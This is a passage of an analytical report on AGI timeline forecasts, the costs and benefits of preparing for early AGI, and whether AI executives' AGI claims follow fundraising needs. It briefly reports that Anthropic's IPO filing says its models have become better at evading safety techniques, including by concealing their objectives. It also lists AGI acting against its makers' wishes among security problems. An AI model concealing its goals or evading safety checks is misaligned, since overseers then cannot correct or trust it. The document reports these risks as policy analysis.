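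On fundamental limits, CFG relied mostly on modelling by one research institute, Epoch AI, which found that data, electricity and chips could probably support continued growth until 2030. CFG acknowledged that there was very little other research to consult. It accepted that simply training larger models might be bringing smaller gains, but said developers had found other ways to make progress, such as letting a model spend longer on a problem before replying. OpenAI's o3, which worked this way, solved 25 percent of the problems on a very hard mathematics test, compared with 2 percent for earlier models. CFG describes progress as a series of S-shaped curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one levels off. The pattern is real, but each new curve can be drawn only after someone has found the method behind it, and CFG doesn't claim to know what the next method will be.

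The last objection is that transformative inventions take decades to spread. CFG answers that electricity needed new wiring in every building, while AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users within about two years, and 65 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organizations used generative AI regularly. CFG's longer report also gives a much lower figure from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which found in early 2024 that 13.5 percent of EU enterprises used AI. Eurostat's figure is probably the more reliable one for officials in Brussels, and it seems to fit the slow adoption that the sceptics describe.

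### What "years rather than decades" rests on

CFG's conclusion that transformative effects could come within "years rather than decades" depends heavily on forecasts, and it compares three kinds. Company executives expected AGI within a few years. CFG acknowledges that they may have said so to attract investors, but thinks they also know more than anyone else about models still in development. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 researchers predicted transformative milestones one to five decades earlier than researchers had a year before. On forecasting sites, where anyone can enter a prediction, the expected date for a fairly demanding version of general AI, including advanced robotics, moved from around 2050 to 2031.

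The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because CFG's three groups aren't really independent. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the same demonstrations impressed executives, professors and amateur forecasters. Forecasters who move their estimate by decades in one year also didn't know much the year before. And some of CFG's evidence points to a longer wait. CFG treats McKinsey's revised estimate of when half of the work activities of 2023 could be automated as a sign of acceleration because the midpoint came forward by about a decade, but the new midpoint is 2045.

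CFG takes early AGI seriously as a possibility and prepares for it, but doesn't predict it. It says that changes could come within a few years, that some claims about AI are overblown, and that policy has to hold up under a range of outcomes, with contingency plans for the most extreme ones. Its paper *AI Preparedness* calls the direction of AI "radically uncertain". The paper sketches five futures, from a plateau in which progress slows to a takeoff in which AI automates its own improvement, and warns governments against betting heavily on any one of them.

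### A forecast with dates and odds

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, does predict early AGI and gives numerical estimates. It is known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI systems automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Many readers took the title as the expected date. The group has since explained that 2027 was its most likely single year, and that its median dates, which it thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. Early in 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about two thirds of its pace.

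The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates in both directions, but mostly closer in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines, though they felt more confident in their methods.

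Three months later they sharply shortened their timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They meant AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given even odds of this by the end of 2028. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. Such AI would meet almost any definition of AGI that excludes manual work.

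The main reason for the change was a study of Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress about 1.7 times. Their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with their most aggressive forecaster's settings. They stress that the figure applies to the pace of the whole research effort, which is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Presumably this is because faster employees still have to wait for experiments to run.

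They then estimated when the superhuman researcher would arrive in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the model.
- Extending what staff at AI companies say about how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how many of its research tasks AI performs gives late 2027.
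- Running their full model, but keeping only the simulated histories that match a speed-up of 1.7 times, gives a median of February 2027.

The dates are close together, but nearly all of the methods rely on what one company and its staff report about themselves, either directly or through METR. If the reports are too optimistic, these methods will all be wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep secrets from other developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it added that much of the redacted evidence allowed several interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which they wouldn't have to do with a published experiment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development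 amid slowdown calls* (2026) described the comparison differently, as twice the pace of a year ago.

METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end, 80 percent of the extra speed gives a speed-up of about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues try out for May 2026. In that case very little would have happened since the spring. When a model gives a 4 percent chance to an observation that is itself a rough estimate, the low probability is partly a reason to doubt the estimate. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but doubted that these would change the main conclusions.

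Still, this is a better kind of timeline claim than most that executives make. It specifies an event and a date, gives odds, and explains what changed, and anyone will be able to check it in about a year. Its proponents also aren't using it to sell AI. They want an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, because they think companies don't know how to align such a system and that China could probably steal the method for training it. They presumably hope governments will take this advice and the forecast will turn out wrong.

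### Planning without predicting

RAND, the security institute, has done the most to separate planning for AGI from predicting when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, called the emergence of AGI "plausible" and its pace "uncertain and hotly debated". Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top one percent of human programmers. The government should have an answer ready even if nobody can predict the date of such an announcement.

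Mitre's five problems are:

- AGI might give one country a sudden decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that prevents any retaliation.
- It might shift the balance of power more gradually as armies adopt it.
- It might teach amateurs to build dangerous weapons.
- It might act on its own against its makers' wishes.
- The race to build it might itself cause a war.

Mitre agrees with the adoption-first analysts on the second problem, since military history suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. The fifth problem is the most relevant to the argument about hype, because a government might attack a rival out of a belief that the rival is about to reach AGI, even if it is nowhere near it. Exaggerated timeline claims could therefore be dangerous, and a defence ministry would have reason to plan for other countries believing them.

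In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue that national security leaders should be ready to adapt whether they are "bullish or bearish" about AI. They cite the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, each of which upset an American president's plans. In each case, officials could have foreseen the underlying forces but hadn't planned for the worst result. The examples are a little too convenient because they are all disasters that happened. A fair count would include the disasters that governments prepared for at great expense and that never came. But Chorev and Predd are asking for plans, which cost little to make.

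RAND has been planning for the possibility that AGI arrives within a few years. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, participants receive a scenario that is both an immediate crisis for the United States and a sign of where AI may be heading. They work out what the crisis means, with someone playing the national security adviser. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd rely even less on dates. They think the threshold for AGI may be unknowable, and that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and armies whether or not a company crosses it soon. In these papers, RAND's analysts, who speak for themselves and not for the institute, prepare for early AGI without predicting it.

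A workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, came to a similar conclusion. According to *AI National Security Scenarios*, its main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. The finding is about preparation, so a participant who saw a one-in-twenty chance of AGI or superintelligence in that time could have agreed with it.

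*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is harder to classify. A group of experts, among them the economists Monika Schnitzer and Philippe Aghion, published it in September 2026. The strategy doesn't rest on a date for AGI, but it calls for "urgent and far-reaching action beginning this year" and says Europe's window is closing every month. Its main aim is guaranteed access to the most capable AI systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reported that it also calls for Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Spending on that scale requires much more confidence about the future than planning does.

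### When does preparing pay?

Suppose preparing for early AGI costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 units if early AGI came. If the probability of early AGI is *p*, preparing saves 20 × *p* units on average, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 1/20, or 5 percent. In general, preparing is worthwhile when the probability of early AGI exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would avert.

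This reasoning is behind Ó hÉigeartaigh's remark about aliens landing by 2030. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at only 10 percent should still prepare, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. Planners therefore don't need to win the argument over timelines. Showing that Amodei is probably wrong about the date, or that Altman had a financial reason for giving one, doesn't bring the probability below 5 percent.

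The figure of 20 must be the loss that preparation prevents, which may be far smaller than the loss from AGI going badly. If an unprepared country would lose 200 and preparation would cut that by a tenth, the loss averted is 20. If preparation is half as effective as planners hope, the loss averted is 10 and the threshold doubles to 10 percent. Planners tend to say much more about the size of the danger than about how far their proposals would reduce it. The effectiveness of those proposals is the weakest part of their case, because nobody has much experience of preparing for AGI.

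The rule can also justify almost anything if the assumed loss is large enough. If preparing would avert a loss of a million, the rule would justify it at one chance in a million. AlgorithmWatch made this complaint about extinction, and it applies here. A planner who assumes a huge loss should have to explain how the proposed measure would prevent it.

### What preparing for the wrong future costs

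Sceptics reply that the cost in this calculation is too low. A government that plans around early AGI will pay for staff and exercises, but it may also subsidize companies that don't need the money, adopt arms-race policies, and put off dealing with present harms. If these raise the total cost from 1 to 3, the threshold rises to 3/20, or 15 percent. Someone who gives early AGI a 10 percent chance would then be justified in preparing under the planners' figures but not under the sceptics'.

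A planner might object that the hidden costs arise only if AGI doesn't come early, since a subsidy that proved necessary wasn't wasted. This is partly right but changes little. If the extra cost of 2 applies only when AGI doesn't come early, the threshold is 3/22, or about 14 percent.

There are examples of each hidden cost, and public subsidy is the clearest. Fifteen percent of the world's AI computing capacity would be expensive to own if demand fell or smaller models proved good enough. Caudron, a Belgian consultant, makes a version of the sceptics' argument in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, a reply to "Europe 2031", a scenario in which the EU collapses because it invested too little. Caudron wants Europe to stop competing to build the most powerful model and put its effort into adopting useful ones. The essay is less convincing when it claims that no superpower could use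 powerful AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order, since much smaller attacks could still do a lot of damage.

RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also worry about an arms race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will keep a lasting advantage, is a serious danger to the United States. On this view, racing raises the cost of preparing and reduces the loss averted, because it makes the worst outcomes more likely. If a package that includes racing costs 3 and averts a loss of only 12, the threshold is 25 percent. This argument applies to planners who think preparing means reaching AGI first, though sceptics could use it against planners in general.

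The neglect of present harms is harder to measure. The European strategy lists the subjects it left out, including the distribution of AI's gains, its effects on the environment, education and child safety, and how to support adoption. It calls all of them important and urgent. One document can't cover everything, and the contributors say they took no money or direction from companies or governments. But neglect usually happens this way, with serious people spending a summer on the future of AI and leaving the subjects closest to AI Now's concerns for others to deal with.

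The sceptics' 15 percent threshold treats preparation as a single package, but governments can adopt some parts without the others. Suppose the package that costs 3 and averts losses of 20 has two parts. Plans, testing and trained staff cost 1 and avert 15, while subsidies and racing cost 2 and avert the remaining 5. The first part is worth its cost if the chance of early AGI is above 1/15, or about 7 percent, and the second only if the chance is above 2/5, or 40 percent. Someone who put the chance at 20 percent and applied the average threshold of 15 percent would mistakenly buy the subsidies too. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to real ones. Officials should judge each measure by what it adds, rather than use the good ratio of inexpensive measures to justify expensive ones.

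Much of the dispute over probability matters less when the measures are considered separately. Lindsay's estimate of "approximately zero" rules out any measure that would be useful only if AGI came early, while the odds given by Lifland and colleagues could justify even very expensive ones. Most officials' estimates fall in between, where cheap measures are justified and expensive ones need a separate argument.

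### Measures that pay under either view

A measure can also be useful if AGI stays far off, and this lowers the threshold further. If preparation costs 1 and brings ordinary benefits worth 0.6, its real cost is 0.4 and the threshold is 2 percent. If the ordinary benefits are worth 1 or more, the measure pays whatever the probability, and a sceptic and a planner can vote for it without settling their argument. CFG looked for options of this kind and listed twenty for Europe. Several measures that the planners and the sceptics have each proposed seem to qualify:

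| Measure | If AGI comes within a few years | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff and testing capacity in government | Officials learn early what a new model can do | They can check companies' claims about products on sale |
| Compulsory reports of serious AI incidents | Early signs that companies are losing control | A record of failures for regulators and courts |
| Faster repair of software in hospitals, banks and power grids | Fewer openings for attacks by AI | Fewer openings for ordinary criminals |
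| Trials of AI inside public agencies | Agencies know how to use better systems when they arrive | Better services, or cheap lessons about what doesn't work |
| Crisis exercises and written plans | Somebody has thought about the first week | A few days of officials' time |

Building government expertise probably has the widest support. Mitre advises government to understand the technology first, then experiment with uses and prepare for contingencies. Castro, Scanlon and Egan all want Washington to spend more on this expertise, and giving government testers access to Mythos would be one way to address Khlaaf's complaint about that model. A government that could measure AI capabilities itself would also have less need to decide whether to believe Altman.

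Some at RAND support resilience for similar reasons. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes", with an AI industry that can withstand shocks and defences against other countries' AI weapons. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) treats resilience and risk management as core elements of a competitive national strategy. The ability to recover from a cyberattack is useful whether a person or an AI wrote the attack.

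Guaranteed access to the best models is worth having even if AGI is not near, provided it is inexpensive, but an expensive version may not be. The June export controls showed Europeans that Washington could cut them off from Anthropic's newest models overnight, which would have hurt any hospital or company that relied on them, whether or not AGI was near. Contracts and a choice of suppliers would reduce that danger. The European strategy concentrates on access to foreign models because a successful European project to build its own would be extremely expensive. Buying 15 percent of the world's computing capacity would make sense if early AGI were likely or if ordinary demand filled the data centres. Its supporters would have a stronger case if they showed that ordinary demand alone would cover the cost.

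A pause in frontier development, which Lifland and colleagues want now, is justified under only one of the two views. A sceptic sees lost medicines, lost income and an advantage for China, with no benefit. Someone who believes that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive next year and that nobody can control it would accept almost any sacrifice to prevent that. But governments can make a later pause possible without giving up much. They can agree in advance on which test results or incidents would trigger one, find out how to verify that companies and rival states are complying, and give an agency the legal power to act. A sceptic who is sure that the trigger will never be met risks little by agreeing to it, except that officials might set it off by mistake.

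## Whether AGI claims follow the companies' need for money

Officials who weigh the cost of preparing for AGI against the chance that it comes early need an estimate of that chance. Executives at AI companies know more than anyone else about unreleased models, but they also have a financial interest in what they say. Critics charge that the executives' claims about AGI depend on what their companies need from investors. The best-documented case for this charge is a report about OpenAI by the journalist Brian Merchant, which AI Now published in December 2024, six months before *Artificial Power*.

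### OpenAI's "soft promise"

*AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) starts with a public event in spring 2019, where the technology journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. Altman answered that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might get some. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman insisted that he believed it.

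Merchant concludes that before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, it had no business model and relied on the promise of AGI instead. Investors tolerated this because years of near-zero interest rates had accustomed them to backing companies like Uber and WeWork, which lost money but promised enormous scale. Merchant thinks that talk of AGI also helped OpenAI recruit researchers and later sell software to other companies. A machine that outperforms people at most paid work will appeal to managers who want to cut labour costs.

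Altman's answer settles part of the question, since he said publicly that OpenAI had promised its investors AGI. But it also suggests that AGI was not only a pitch, because a calculating salesman would have had good reason to invent a more ordinary plan for making money.

### The chronology

Merchant then goes through OpenAI's announcements from 2015 onwards. He argues that the company mostly used the term AGI at "crucial junctures" in its fundraising, or when it wanted to remind the media how much was at stake. These are the main entries:

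| Date | What was happening | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit | It will work on "human-level AI", free of any need for financial return |
| April 2018 | Two months earlier, Musk left and OpenAI said it was seeking more funders | The charter makes AGI the company's mission |
| March 2019 | OpenAI sets up a "capped-profit" company, which can take investors' money but limits their returns | It needs billions of dollars to build safe AGI |
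| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | The headline says Microsoft is supporting "beneficial AGI" |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | AI will become "increasingly safe, useful, and powerful", with no mention of AGI |
| May 2024 | Several scandals, including Scarlett Johansson's complaint that OpenAI had imitated her voice | A new safety committee, and a new model on "our path to AGI" |
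| July 2024 | Business customers are growing impatient, in Merchant's view | A five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI, which it plans to show investors |

The March and July 2019 entries are funding announcements. An organization that asks for money says what the money is for, so these entries show that AGI was part of the pitch, but they can't show that OpenAI talked about it more when it was short of money. The charter is the only statement from 2018 and 2019 that could have come at another time. Of the 24 months in those two years, 16 fell within three months of one of Merchant's funding events (February 2018, March 2019 and July 2019), so a charter published in a randomly chosen month would have had a two-in-three chance of looking suspiciously close to one.

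Merchant also reports a case that doesn't fit the fundraising charge. OpenAI's January 2023 deal with Microsoft was ten times the size of the 2019 one, but the passage he quotes from OpenAI's statement didn't mention AGI. He points out that Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 two months later, but they worked for the investor, which had already agreed to pay. The charge could still hold if ChatGPT was already so popular that OpenAI didn't need to talk about AGI to raise money. That is plausible, and it implies that AGI talk should fade as products succeed. Brockman's "AGI era" remark in September 2026 doesn't fit this well, because by then OpenAI had about a billion users.

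The May 2024 entry is also weak. Merchant suggests that OpenAI used AGI to blunt a run of bad publicity, but a company that has just started training a large model has an ordinary reason to mention it. He chose all the statements from one company's record, without counting how many announcements left AGI out or checking what other companies said in the same months. Because he treats both scandals and funding rounds as suspicious moments, it is hard to think of a time when a mention of AGI would have counted against his argument.

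None of the announcements he quotes gives a date for AGI, either. The chronology shows how OpenAI described its goal, but it offers little evidence on whether executives bring their forecasts forward when they need money, which is what a government assessing AGI forecasts for 2028 needs to know.

### A belief that costs billions

OpenAI has its own explanation for the pattern. In March 2024 it wrote that its leaders had tried in early 2017 to work out a plausible path to AGI and realized that it would take computing power costing billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. If this is true, the belief in AGI created the need for money, and the charter, the new company and the Microsoft deal would still have followed in the order Merchant describes.

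We should be a little wary of this account because OpenAI published it seven years after the event, while Musk was suing over the change from a nonprofit. Merchant suggests that the company may have been preparing to sell products. But in July 2019 OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean changing its focus. It licensed technology to Microsoft instead. Merchant also accepts that ChatGPT's success surprised the company, and OpenAI's board learned of the launch from Twitter. OpenAI looks more like a research group that needed computers than a firm with a product plan.

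Musk and Altman had a commercial motive even before OpenAI existed. Merchant thinks they wanted to hold back Google, which then dominated AI, and that their warnings about dangerous AI helped by making a lab competing with Google look more responsible. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that somebody other than Google should do it first. The email clearly shows rivalry with Google, but it also shows that Altman believed powerful AI was coming, and he was writing privately to Musk, not for publicity.

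A better test of the fundraising charge would separate these explanations. It would need:

- Every public statement by several companies over several years, not a selection.
- Readers who rate each statement for whether it mentions AGI and how soon it expects AGI, without knowing when the company was raising money.
- A period fixed in advance, such as the three months before a funding round closes. Statements made after the money arrives can't have attracted it.
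- A comparison with labs that don't raise money from outside, such as Google DeepMind, and with researchers who have nothing to sell.
- A record of new models, because companies tend to raise money after a technical success, which would also make their staff more optimistic.

If OpenAI mentioned AGI in 30% of its announcements shortly before funding rounds and in 10% at other times, that would support the charge that its AGI claims follow its need for money. But if DeepMind's mentions rose in the same months, industry-wide excitement about a new model would be a better explanation. Such a study wouldn't be expensive, since the statements and the dates of the larger funding rounds are mostly public.

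### The $100 billion definition

In July 2019 OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its largest early backer, so a declaration of AGI could determine which models Microsoft had a right to use. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate $100 billion in profits.

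By Merchant's figures, OpenAI's revenue that year was running at $3.4 billion, so the threshold was about 29 times its annual sales, before subtracting any costs. The definition is better evidence about Microsoft than about Altman, though critics of AGI talk often cite it as proof that the term is really about money. Microsoft had reason to make sure that OpenAI couldn't end the arrangement by simply announcing AGI, whether it thought AGI was close or thought AGI talk was empty, so the clause doesn't show which it believed.

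The rest of the deal suggests that Microsoft didn't need to believe in AGI. It received a share of OpenAI's sales and the right to use the technology in its own products, and much of its investment took the form of credits for its own cloud service. Merchant observes that these terms let it profit from nearly any outcome. That weakens the idea that the promise of AGI brought in the largest investment.

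In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any built after AGI. They changed the contract again in 2026, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that the new terms left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. By late July Microsoft had also given up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, the word "AGI" was probably worth much less to either company than in 2019.

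### From one company to the stock market

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, makes the same charge against the whole industry in two working papers for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research organization in New York. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, Storm (2025) calls AGI ill-defined and "perhaps more of a marketing concept" for persuading financiers. Storm mainly argues that language models had peaked, that building larger ones wouldn't lead to AGI, and that the resulting bubble was about to burst. The evidence included disappointment with GPT-5, an Apple study in which models failed a well-known puzzle even when researchers gave them the method for solving it, and an MIT study that found 95 percent of companies' trials of generative AI were failing.

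The argument depends on AGI being out of reach. If present methods can't produce it, executives who promise it soon are wrong, and their need for money helps explain the promise. But models have improved a great deal since September 2025, and the claim that they had peaked was mistaken. In April 2026 Storm pointed out that the best AI system could complete only 2.5 percent of the paid freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index. In November Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The need for money can still explain exaggeration, but Storm can no longer cite the technology's failure as evidence that executives exaggerated.

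Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, makes the accusation much more strongly, calling executives' predictions of both abundance and ruin "a deliberate strategy to sustain the hype". Storm thinks these predictions are impossible to disprove, like Bertrand Russell's example of a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. Storm's examples include Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs and a February 2026 prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that AI could replace every white-collar job in 18 months.

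Storm is right that executives change their definitions. Less than two months after that prediction, Suleyman described AGI as models that deliver "product value" to millions of enterprises, a definition Storm mocks by pointing out that mobile phones would meet it. But many of the predictions can be disproved. Suleyman's has a deadline of August 2027. He also predicted in 2023 that models would largely stop making things up by 2025. Storm counts that prediction as a failure, so it could be disproved, unlike the existence of the teapot.

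The word "deliberate" is even harder to justify, since Storm's evidence for it is the number of predictions. One of the paper's own examples is evidence against it. Daniela Amodei, who founded Anthropic with her brother Dario and is its president, said that the number of jobs AI could do without human help was "vanishingly small". If Anthropic had a deliberate strategy of frightening people about jobs, its two best-known founders would presumably have made consistent claims about them.

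Storm's lists also allow a rough version of the comparison that Merchant doesn't make. Musk and Amodei, whose companies were raising large sums from investors, gave much earlier dates than Hassabis, whose lab Google pays for, which fits the fundraising charge. Two other executives don't fit it. Mark Zuckerberg said that superintelligence was "in sight", and Suleyman made perhaps the boldest claim of all, although Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI out of profits from their other businesses. The valuation charge might still apply to them, since both companies have share prices to support. Five executives are too few to settle the matter.

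Storm does have evidence that stories about AI can affect markets. In February 2026 a small firm called Citrini Research published an essay set in June 2028, when AI has worked so well that mass unemployment has caused a financial crisis. The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction, but on February 23 the Dow Jones index fell sharply and investors sold shares in software and payments companies. Storm remarks that the essay contained little that AI executives hadn't already been saying. Investors had taken the executives' warnings calmly, and Storm thinks they reacted this time because they were nervous about high prices and looking for an excuse to sell. If so, the story mattered less than the state of the market when it appeared.

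### What Anthropic told its investors

Until Anthropic's flotation on November 19, 2026, the main evidence was press releases, interviews and essays, in which companies can say almost anything about the future. The flotation added a registration statement, which a company has to file before it can sell shares to the public in the United States. Investors can sue if the statement contains important falsehoods or leaves out something they needed to know, so it is a good place to look for the claims a company is willing to be held to.

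Anthropic didn't need new investors to survive 2026, but it may well need them, or very fast growth, to pay for its plans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, although Storm had written in April that AI companies would in all likelihood never become profitable. But Anthropic had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash.

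The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public purpose as the responsible development of "advanced AI", not AGI. Amodei has long preferred other terms, such as "powerful AI". The closest thing to an AGI claim is in the business plan. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Anthropic made this very ambitious claim to investors, who can sue if it is misleading, so it is good evidence that the company's leaders take self-improving AI seriously as a business matter, though not that they know when it will arrive.

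Anthropic's IPO filing gives more space to the danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing of more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that Anthropic's risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported more specific admissions. Anthropic said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also said it may lose sight of its own operations as its models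 write more of its code and do more of its safety research, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk, together with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Mowshowitz complained that the same document mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger to make the company sound like a normal business. They differ partly because Ortutay, a business reporter, compares Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Amodei says elsewhere. In September Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet.

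If Anthropic's warnings were mainly a way to attract investors, we would expect them to be strongest in its prospectus, which is written for investors. Mowshowitz's reading suggests they weren't. Neither a long risk section nor a warning of extinction in a prospectus is strong evidence of sincerity or salesmanship, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits.

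In *The Superintelligence Racket*, published in In These Times on the day of the flotation, Alberto Toscano considers the warnings and the profits a single enterprise. He borrows the sociologist Charles Tilly's definition of a racketeer, someone who creates a danger and then sells protection from it. Anthropic's largest investors are also its suppliers. It has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion for computing power. Google's $33 billion investment has grown to more than $140 billion, and Amazon's $18 billion investment to more than $250 billion.

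Those gains show how much money depends on confidence in AI, but Tilly's definition fits Anthropic badly. A racketeer's customers pay to be left alone, whereas Anthropic's mostly pay for software that writes code and does other office work, and they would presumably buy it even if they had never heard warnings of extinction. Toscano's figures are better evidence for the valuation charge, though Google and Amazon, the investors who gained most from the rise in price, aren't giving the warnings.

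### Who believes it

Merchant writes that many people at OpenAI clearly believe in the risks of AI, but that whether they do is "immaterial" because the risks help with marketing anyway. This is fair as an argument about effects, but if many insiders believe what they say, companies' need for money may explain why they say it so loudly without explaining why they believe it.

Altman's beliefs seem to predate OpenAI. In February 2015, ten months before it launched, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Merchant sees this as the start of a campaign against Google. That is possible, but it would be an unusually roundabout one, since Altman hadn't yet proposed a lab to Musk.

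Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is stronger evidence, because he gave up stock options by leaving. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he left two months before they would have vested. The flotation was about ten weeks away, so they might have been worth a great deal. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) added that one of his worries was that people underestimate what AI can do, which is roughly the opposite of the hype charge. Hubinger, who stayed at the company, replied that Coxon was right, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

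The account of the stock options comes from Coxon himself, and one person's sacrifice is weak evidence about the motives of the executives he left behind. It also doesn't show that he is right, since people often give up money for mistaken beliefs. But his sacrifice does make it hard to argue that everyone in the industry who expects superintelligence soon says so for the money.

Forecasts from people with no stake in the companies are more useful for judging dates. The AI Futures Project sells no AI and still has short timelines, although Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, so its views didn't develop entirely outside the industry. CFG also consulted forecasting sites, where almost nobody can raise money by making a prediction, and their forecasts pointed to 2031. This is within Hassabis's range and several years later than the dates from Amodei and Musk. The gap may reflect bias, though the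 forecasting sites also required advanced robotics, which would make their date later.

### How much a biased forecast is worth

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will come early. An AI executive then announces that it will. The official believes executives would say this 95 percent of the time if AGI were coming early, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't, because the claim helps them raise money.

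Imagine 1,000 possible futures that fit what the official knows now. AGI comes early in 300 of them, and executives forecast it in 285 of those. It doesn't come early in the other 700, but executives still forecast it in 560 of those. So the official hears the forecast in 845 futures, and AGI comes early in 285 of them, or about 34 percent. The forecast should therefore raise the official's estimate of the chance of early AGI from 30 percent to 34 percent, which hardly justifies a change in policy.

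If executives would make the forecast just as often either way, the estimate should stay at 30 percent. It shouldn't fall. Sceptics sometimes treat an executive's financial interest as a reason to think AGI less likely, but a statement that carries no information leaves an official exactly where they were. The table adds some other cases, all starting from 30 percent:

| What the official hears | Chance of hearing it if AGI is coming early | Chance of hearing it if it isn't | New estimate |
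|---|---|---|---|
| An executive who profits from it forecasts early AGI | 95% | 80% | 34% |
| An executive who would say it regardless forecasts early AGI | 95% | 95% | 30% |
| A forecaster with nothing to sell forecasts early AGI | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| An executive who profits from AGI says it isn't close | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| An executive who talks about AGI mostly when business is bad forecasts early AGI | 60% | 90% | 22% |

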